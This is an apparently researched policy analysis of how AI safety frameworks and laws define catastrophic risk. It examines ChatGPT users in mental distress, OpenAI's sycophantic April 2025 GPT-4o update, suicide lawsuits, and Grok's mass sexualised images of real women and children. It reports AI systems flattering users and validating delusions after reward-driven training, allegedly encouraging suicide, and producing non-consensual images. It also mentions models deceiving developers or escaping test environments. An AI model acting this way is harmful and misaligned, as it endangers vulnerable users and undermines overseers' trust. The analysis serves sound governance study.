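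In a footnote to that first version, Anthropic said that "broader societal processes" in which AI plays an indirect part were important but outside the policy's scope. It left misinformation, bias and toxicity to its other safety work.

Later versions relied less on figures. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) referred to models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" and gave no death toll. In a footnote on weapons, Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of particular abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, and planned to share the list with other developers and government institutes but not the public. In another footnote, the company said it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it.

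Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, uses the term catastrophic risk "in its plain meaning" to refer generally to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals with legal definitions, including SB 53's, in separate documents.

Anthropic's main separate document is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it outlined on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage or loss of control by AI. Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and reflects what it thinks best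 practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

The compliance framework covers more kinds of danger than the voluntary policy. The policy's current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and manipulation appear only in the compliance framework. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy and its research on societal effects deal with other concerns.

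A cutoff in words has an advantage for some of these dangers because staff can treat the loss of control or the shift in power as the catastrophe itself. Anthropic worries about a model that sabotages the training of its successor, and about automated research that suddenly shifts the balance of power between countries. Neither would immediately kill anyone, so to apply a cutoff in deaths or dollars, staff would have to construct a chain of events leading to the required toll, and the final number would be mostly guesswork.

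Outsiders can't tell where the new cutoff is. An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly have met the 2023 definition, but it might not destabilise global systems, so the new wording may have raised the cutoff without giving a number. Anthropic could still include such an attack, because it introduces its examples with "such as". The policy's only benchmark is for new chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic is concerned with events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed at least seven million people.

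The people the policy is meant to restrain also interpret it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. Outside reviewers may disagree in public, but they too must decide what "the most severe potential harms" means before they can say Anthropic has overlooked one.

Undefined terms cause more trouble in law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal regime, objects that the duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all depend on "severe risk", which the proposal never defines. It compares this with a 2022 law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of those incidents four years after Congress passed it.

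Anthropic seems to agree where governments are concerned. In June 2026, it recommended that they adopt a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, and that the rules cover large companies whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the figure in the state laws (Anthropic, 2026). A company can consistently want a numerical harm threshold in a statute and a verbal one in its own policy, since companies are more likely to dispute a rule that carries a fine. But Anthropic also publishes its policy so that outsiders can hold it to account, and they would need a numerical threshold for that as well.

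### New York and Congress

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's approach. The Future of Privacy Forum treats the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as broadly alike, and found that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely matched them.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced another federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it went to two House committees. The Office of Rep. Trahan's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), puts the cutoff at 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, again in a single incident. The qualifying causes are nearly the same as California's. The most useful difference is that helping someone develop or release a cyber weapon counts, so the hospital attack could qualify even if a human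 hacker directed it.

The bill would change reporting more than it would change the cutoff. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, companies would have to report three of the bill's four types of critical safety incident even if they caused no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception by a model against its own developer, and loss of control. The commentary interprets loss of control to include any model that breaks out of its testing environment, which would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable.

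Officials could use such reports to count near misses, as aviation regulators do, and learn how often models escape control. The field mostly lacks this kind of frequency data. But the reporting triggers concern security and control, so a developer could file every report the bill requires without mentioning a user harmed through an ordinary conversation.

### The European definition

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be tied to the most capable general-purpose models, and its effects must be able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the European market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. "Reach" is close to the idea of frequency, and the definition does not require the damage to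 come from one incident.

The code of practice, which gives companies a way to comply with the Act, names four systemic risks: the weapons group, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under the code, companies should also consider other risks, such as those to public mental health and to non-discrimination. They then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based largely on the code, has three steps: identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them. OpenAI's governance framework has the same steps.

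The European definition could include the 10,000 deaths from bad medical advice more easily than any of the others. A company could hardly deny that so many deaths affect public health, but it could argue that the risk is not specific to the most capable models, because weaker ones give worse advice. The code also leaves much of the work of identifying further risks to the companies. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to satisfy the code, covers only the four named risks.

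### If the number were lower still

If California reduced its figure from 50 people to five, the definition would include a model-run attack on a small clinic that killed eight patients. It would still leave out the medical advice, which kills one person at a time. Even a threshold of one death would leave it out, because the advice is not on the definition's list of causes.

For frequent harms, the rule for counting deaths matters much more than the number required. If the legislature kept the figure of 50 but counted all the deaths that any one fault in a model caused within a year, the 10,000 deaths would be about 200 times the threshold. The 200 deaths a year in the earlier comparison with the military matrix, which no company's severity cutoff covers, would also meet it.

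Such a rule would be harder to apply. A company can see the conversation in which its model recommended the wrong dose, but it usually won't learn that the user died, and a coroner may never see the conversation. Someone would have to match conversations with coroners' records to show that 51 deaths had the same cause. The law would also have to adjust its limit for the number of users, or it would penalise a careful service with a billion users and miss a careless one with a million.

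Legislators have so far addressed common harms by product or type of content, with separate laws on companion chatbots and intimate images. Bad medical advice, insecure code and everyday fraud don't fit neatly into either category, and SB 53's lower cutoff still excludes them.

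## ChatGPT users in mental distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress. Each estimate was a small fraction of 1% of users, but more than half a million people a week. A suicide by one of these users would be a single death, so California's single-incident rule would exclude it, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for it. OpenAI, the courts and some legislatures have dealt with the problem in other ways.

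### From 0.15% to 1.2 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common signs of three kinds of distress are among users active in a given week. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, or mania, a state of extreme energy and often grandiose ideas. About 0.15% may be too attached to ChatGPT, for example at the expense of their relationships or obligations.

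OpenAI did not say how many people these percentages represented. The Australian Psychological Society worked out the numbers for the first two from ChatGPT's total of more than 800 million weekly users. For suicidal planning, the calculation is 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
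| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

The number of people affected can also grow while the rate stays the same. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025. At a constant 0.15%, the number of users with signs of suicidal planning would have grown from 750,000 to 1.2 million in six months. OpenAI appears not to have published new rates in 2026. If the 0.15% rate still held, a service with a billion weekly users would have 1.5 million such users.

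OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. When a condition is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make up a large share of the people flagged. If 1,000 of every million users were planning suicide and the system found 900 of them, wrongly flagging 0.06% of the other 999,000 would add about 600 people. The total would be 1,500 in a million, or 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's figure. But two in five of the people flagged would not be planning suicide, and the system would have missed 100 who were.

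### Distress that users bring with them

Even a perfect count of distressed users would not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because many were in distress before they opened the app, and some may have opened it for that reason.

Comparing ChatGPT's users with the general population could show whether they are unusual, but both figures have to cover the same length of time. As an invented example, if 1.5% of adults made a suicide plan in a year and each remained at risk for five weeks, 1.5% × 5 ÷ 52 = 0.14% of adults would be at risk in an average week. That is almost the same as OpenAI's share, though the example involves no chatbot. A real comparison would also have to allow for the ages and countries of ChatGPT's users, and for people who are suicidal but never mention it to a chatbot.

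Researchers have studied whether chatbots contribute to users' distress mainly by collecting cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 survey responses about mental health harms that people linked to chatbots. Of these reports, 102 involved delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the belief. About a third of the 185 people had a history of mental illness, but only 5.9% had previously had psychosis. The researchers suspected a new illness in 44.9% and a worsening of an existing one in 11.4%.

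These figures make it hard to argue that chatbots only affect people who were already ill. They don't show how common the harm is, because the survey collected reports of harm and had no comparison group. ChatGPT appeared in 68.1% of the reports, which may only reflect its popularity. Lawyers suing OpenAI have cited a March 2025 estimate that about 72% of chatbot users had used ChatGPT.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations in which users became delusional. It also cites a review of a large set of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a chatbot amplifies early signs of vulnerability instead of ending the conversation or helping the user reconnect with reality. Most mental health tests for chatbots examine a single reply,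 so they could miss a problem that builds over hundreds of messages. The paper therefore supports testing long conversations and using a language model to identify harmful behaviours in them.

None of this evidence can show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Someone who rang a helpline because ChatGPT suggested it has little reason to fill in a survey about harm and may never see a psychiatrist. Researchers could measure both the harms and the benefits by randomly giving some people access to a chatbot and comparing them with a group that had none, but they would need a very large trial to detect a change in something as rare as suicide.

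If separate deaths counted together, a very small effect could reach OpenAI's severity cutoff. Each week, 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning, which adds up to 62.4 million cases a year if each person is counted once for every week they show signs. If one in 30,000 of these cases ended in a death that would not have happened without ChatGPT, there would be 2,080 such deaths a year, just above the lowest number that "thousands of people" can mean. If ChatGPT prevented deaths at the same rate, it would save 2,080 people a year. A survey of 185 reports could not detect either effect.

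### The flattering update of April 2025

The best evidence of how OpenAI handled this kind of risk before a release is its own account of a mistake. On 24 April 2025, nine days after the date on version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

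The model became sycophantic because of how OpenAI trained it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

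The update generally scored well on the automated tests OpenAI ran before release, including tests of behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It measured hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Some of its researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process, and no release test measured sycophancy.

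Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. Software has an advantage over a chemical plant in that a company can withdraw a bad update within days, and this supports the argument that a company can leave reversible harms to monitoring. But if the October rates also held in April, around 750,000 people with signs of suicidal planning used ChatGPT that week. OpenAI did not report whether the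 update hurt anyone, and restoring the old model would not undo any decision a user had already made on the updated model's advice.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of minor updates. It admitted that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the risks it tracked. People had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not made a primary focus.

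### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that they also allege OpenAI blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm.

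The Raines also expect to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to releasing GPT-4o, according to a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents them. If a court accepted that evidence, the April 2025 episode would look less like an isolated error.

In its defence, OpenAI argued that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms of use. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reported that the company also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the allegation about the chatbot's other replies, which could still have been dangerous.

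Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the suits claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. They therefore concern the original model, launched in May 2024, and not only the update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

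In February 2026, a judge grouped twelve ChatGPT product liability cases and paused them until a single judge could take charge (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' original request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

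The group of lawsuits has grown quickly. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number could soon double from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. The court does not appear to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

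One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if the company was not careless. The plaintiffs in Raine argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt the company from strict product liability. The families would then have to rely on claims such as negligence, which requires them to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

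Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, about six months after OpenAI announced its improved model. His is the most recent death in the coordinated cases. His father's suit alleges that when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The court has not ruled on these claims. If they are true, the new safeguards failed in at least one long series of conversations, though they may still have greatly improved the model's responses on average.

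A separate case about a murder and suicide is before a federal court. Judge Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to have it wait for the Californian proceedings, the Daily Journal reported. He noted that a claim of failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about. This gives developers an incentive not to measure their users' distress, because doing so creates evidence of what they knew.

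State governments have joined private plaintiffs in suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The examples include suicide, delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Consumer protection law thus covers several harms that frontier frameworks leave out, and it doesn't require the states to show that any of these harms caused 50 deaths in a single event.

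The number of lawsuits is no better than the number of flagged users as an estimate of harm. Before suing, a family has to find the conversations, suspect that they mattered and get a lawyer. The Habibs waited three months for information from the investigators who had Mathias's devices. But a lawsuit is only an allegation, and some of the deaths might have happened without ChatGPT.

### Behaviour rules and new baseline tests

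In October 2025, OpenAI made the Model Spec's rules on distress more explicit. The model should support users' real relationships, avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be linked to distress, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk. Such rules can stop a release only if someone tests whether the model follows them. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI approved the April update.

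The bigger change was to OpenAI's baseline safety tests, the standard set for new models. These had long covered suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, analysing the models' replies or rating them. The results compare the October version of GPT-5 with two earlier models.

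| Area | GPT-5, August version: desired replies | GPT-5, October version: desired replies | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The largest gains were in the two areas that OpenAI was only then adding to its baseline tests. OpenAI had released the August version to hundreds of millions of people before it introduced a test on which that version scored 27%. This is fairly good evidence that testing for a lesser harm makes a company reduce it, although OpenAI designed both the training and the automated tests, and a model can improve more on a test than in real use.

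The failure rates in the table come from cases OpenAI deliberately chose to be hard, so multiplying the 9% rate for suicide by 1.2 million people would not give the number of victims. In real conversations, OpenAI estimated that the October model gave 65% fewer undesired replies about suicide, 65% fewer in difficult conversations about other mental health problems, and about 80% fewer on emotional reliance. It didn't publish the starting rates, so outsiders can't work out how many undesired replies remain. Growth in users also offsets part of the gain. If the rate fell by 65% while the number of users rose by 60%, the total number of undesired replies would fall by only 44%, since 0.35 × 1.6 = 0.56.

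OpenAI published these results but set no minimum score for releasing a model. Choosing one would be difficult, because the clinicians agreed on only 71 to 77% of the replies they rated. A minimum of 95%, for example, would require more precision than their ratings can provide. A company could still require every new model to do at least as well as the last one, as Cohere does for bias and insecure code.

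### Protections for teenagers, court orders and companion chatbot laws

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI set out a 120-day plan that included stronger protections for teenagers and an option to add a trusted contact. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company had also begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which apply its safety rules more consistently. OpenAI introduced parental controls that autumn. These measures act on individual accounts and conversations after a model is in use, so they can't hold back a release. Parental controls also work only if a parent sees a reason to turn them on, and Mathias Habib's father said the family had never worried about ChatGPT.

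Courts have no severity cutoff, so one death is enough for a lawsuit, and the complaints put detailed allegations on the public record. Courts can also act quickly when the request is narrow. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account stay blocked and that OpenAI hand over his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Deciding whether a model was defective takes far longer. The Raines' case was still unresolved after 15 months, during which OpenAI released several new models. The prospect of damages may make a company more careful before its next launch, but courts don't review models before release.

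Legislators have focused on companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up something like a relationship. *DelusionEval* notes that the US Congress held five hearings in 2025 that dealt with chatbots and mental health. California passed SB 243 the same year, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the law, an operator may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. The operator must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. Injured users can sue. New York requires a similar protocol.

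SB 243 is stricter in one respect than SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk, because it can keep a product off the market. But the condition is only that a protocol exists, so a chatbot that missed half of all suicidal users could meet it if the operator had followed a reasonable procedure. The annual number of referrals will also be hard to interpret, since it could rise because more users are in danger, detection has improved or the service has grown. It is uncertain whether the law covers a general assistant like ChatGPT. However, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users (about 1.2 million people) may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, which suggests that many treat it as a companion.

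### How much the framework's exclusion mattered

OpenAI could have stopped the April update even though its Preparedness Framework left out emotional harm. It had safety tests outside the framework that could block a launch, and its leaders could have withheld the update based on the testers' feedback alone. But they lacked a test for sycophancy and a rule for what to do when testers' feedback conflicted with user ratings.

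Adding a category to the framework might not have supplied either in time. OpenAI checks for frontier risks when a model may be at the frontier, but this was one of a series of updates to an existing model's personality and helpfulness. The persuasion category that OpenAI had just removed would probably also have missed the problem, because its sample tests measured how far a model could change people's minds, and a sycophantic model harms people by agreeing with them. It would also have been hard to show that emotional harm met the five criteria for a tracked category, especially the one on severity.

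The exclusion probably delayed OpenAI's response. OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance in April 2025, but it didn't announce until October that it would add the subject to its standard tests, after a failed update, the Raines' lawsuit and a lot of bad publicity. If emotional reliance had been a tracked category, the framework would have required threat scenarios, a threshold and published results from the start. Nobody can say how many people the six-month delay harmed, because the studies don't show how much distress ChatGPT causes.

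The promise to block launches over bad behaviour is the closest OpenAI has come to treating these harms like the ones in its framework. In one way it goes further, because a tester's judgement can be enough to block a launch without a measured score. But an unwritten limit is easy to relax when a launch is urgent and users like the product, which were roughly the conditions in April 2025. The public might never hear about a model that OpenAI withheld for encouraging delusions, and outsiders would have no published threshold to hold the company to if it released one despite its testers' doubts.

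## xAI's framework and Grok's sexualised images

A severity cutoff of a single death could cover a suicide to which a chatbot had contributed, if separate cases were added together. But a lower cutoff would still leave out harms that kill nobody and destroy no property. Around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted an estimated three million sexualised images in eleven days on X, the social network that xAI also owned. Users had asked Grok to undress women in real photographs, and some of the images showed children. xAI's safety framework would not have covered these images, however low its cutoff in deaths or dollars had been.

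### From a hundred deaths to no figure

In autumn 2025, xAI worked under a Risk Management Framework dated 20 August, which covered malicious use and loss of control. On malicious use, xAI (2025) focused on requests with a real, predictable chance of causing "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

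On 30 December, a day before requests for images surged, xAI (2025) replaced this document with a framework written to comply with California's SB 53. The new framework quoted the state's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a cutoff of "more than 50 people" or $1 billion. xAI said the framework was not limited to that definition, but the scenarios it described were about mass violence, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

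Both versions also include a broader rule that models should decline requests showing clear intent to commit a crime that risks severe harm to others. The rule arguably covers sexual images of children, but xAI set no test for how well Grok followed it. The company's two numerical conditions for releasing a model were that the model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and that it lie in fewer than half the cases on a benchmark of honesty under pressure.

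A model can fail the honesty test in xAI's framework without causing any deaths. xAI included the test because it thinks deceptive models are harder to control. The company could have set a similar limit on how often Grok agreed to undress someone in an image, so the framework left these images out more because of the dangers xAI chose to cover than because of its format.

The current version, in force since 30 June 2026, has no casualty or damage figure. xAI (2026) adopts the four dangers named in the European code of practice: the weapons group, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company estimates the probability and severity of each and releases a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The framework mentions "fundamental rights" only as something that these four dangers might damage, though the term could describe what happened to the women in the pictures.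 It allows xAI to add other risks but doesn't mention sexual images.

### How many images, and how many of children

The feature let anyone on X reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok then posted the result publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

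The New York Times estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, made another estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, studied a third set of images for the research group AI Forensics.

| | New York Times | CCDH | AI Forensics |
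|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random | 20,000, with no filter for content |
| Period | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | Anyone in minimal clothing |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
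| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million | None |
| Children | No estimate | 101 in the sample, so about 23,000 in total | 30 girls or young women in minimal clothing |

All three groups used AI models to sort the images. The Times and AI Forensics also checked some of the results by hand.

The figure for children is the least certain. With only 101 cases in the CCDH's sample, chance alone could put the true total between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if the CCDH judged every age correctly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least 23,000", which treats the middle of the range as a minimum. Bouchaud's 30 images are 0.15% of his sample, less than a third of the CCDH's share. If that rate had held throughout the CCDH's period, the total would be about 7,000, but Bouchaud stopped collecting on 1 January, a day after the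 surge began. Some of the children in Bouchaud's sample looked younger than five.

Some of the sexualised images may also have been made with consent. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH did not look at the original photos or the requests, so it could not tell who had agreed. If an adult asked Grok to change the swimsuit in her own holiday photo, the result would count towards the three million. Such cases were probably unusual, since Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies calling on Grok came from someone other than the author of the post, although that figure includes people who were only asking a question.

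Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the detection company Copyleaks counted roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December among the images it observed, far below the 190 a minute implied by the CCDH's total. Copyleaks's estimate covered the day the surge began, and the company called it conservative.

These figures exclude images that people made privately. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

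### Two weeks of restrictions

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, according to the Times, though Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives the date as 9 January. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate app and website kept making sexual images in private.

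On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still public on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that people could still open images from deleted posts using the images' direct web addresses. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

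In both 2025 frameworks, xAI presented Grok's public account on X as a safety advantage, because the company could monitor it and respond rapidly. The sexualised images appeared on that account, and the first restriction came eight days after Musk's post. But xAI had promised to respond only to the kinds of risk the framework covered, so its slow response to the images didn't break that promise.

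### The laws that regulators used

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a case a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a separate fault in its age checks. It has not yet published a provisional finding.

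In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images made by the standalone version of Grok, because the Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. Britain's data protection regulator began investigating whether X and xAI had processed people's personal data lawfully. Possessing sexual images of children, real or artificial, was already a crime in Britain, as was sharing an intimate image of anyone without consent. Since 6 February, the criminal law has also prohibited creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images.

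The European Commission opened its case on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Bellissens, in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026), identifies the relevant provisions as Articles 34 and 35, which require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

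The Digital Services Act regulates platforms, but it is closer to the military's risk matrix than California's frontier safety law is. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a case about scam adverts, the European Commission objected partly that Meta did not properly assess the "severity and probability" of the risk. Individual scams are small, but the Commission objected to millions of them. X's assessments suggest how a company can satisfy such a duty on paper. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

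The EU has also amended its AI Act to ban nudification apps, with effect from 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies may not put an AI system on the European market unless it has adequate safeguards against making non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. The ban is on the Act's list of forbidden practices, alongside social scoring, and is separate from the rules on systemic risk from the most capable models.

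For adults, the EU ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis, so a large share of the three million images might still be lawful.

Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, notes that California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January. SB 53 would have been of little use to him, because its list of causes does not include making sexual images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Its requirement that platforms remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request took effect only in May 2026. People have also sued xAI. Vergnolle reports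 unproven claims that the company trained Grok on child abuse material and failed to use "industry-standard guardrails".

### Rating an image by severity and frequency

On the military scale, which runs from no lost working day to death, the rating depends on what the rater counts as injury.

| Harm from one image | Severity class | Frequency across X | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury and no lost working day | Negligible | Frequent | Medium |
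| Distress that keeps the person off work for a day | Marginal | Probably frequent | Serious |
| Permanent partial disability through mental illness | Critical | Unknown | Medium to High |
| Suicide | Catastrophic | Unknown | Medium to High |

If only one image in 1,000 made somebody lose a day's work, 3,000 days of work would be lost in eleven days, so the harm would still be frequent. The frequency is known to within a factor of two or so, at least for sexualised images of every kind, and the argument is over severity. With most disasters, engineers roughly agree on how bad the event would be and argue about how likely it is.

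Cohere gave even written stories containing child sexual abuse the highest severity in its table. Almost nobody would accept rating a realistic sexualised picture of a real child as negligible, but an engineer who applied the military scale correctly could do so if the child was too young to learn of the picture and nobody missed work.

California's SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property towards its $1 billion threshold, so court-awarded damages for distress would not count, even if they reached $1 billion. That total would be about $333 for each of the three million images, or about $43,000 for each of the estimated 23,000 images of children. A court might well award more than $43,000 to a single victim.

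### What a wider scale would need

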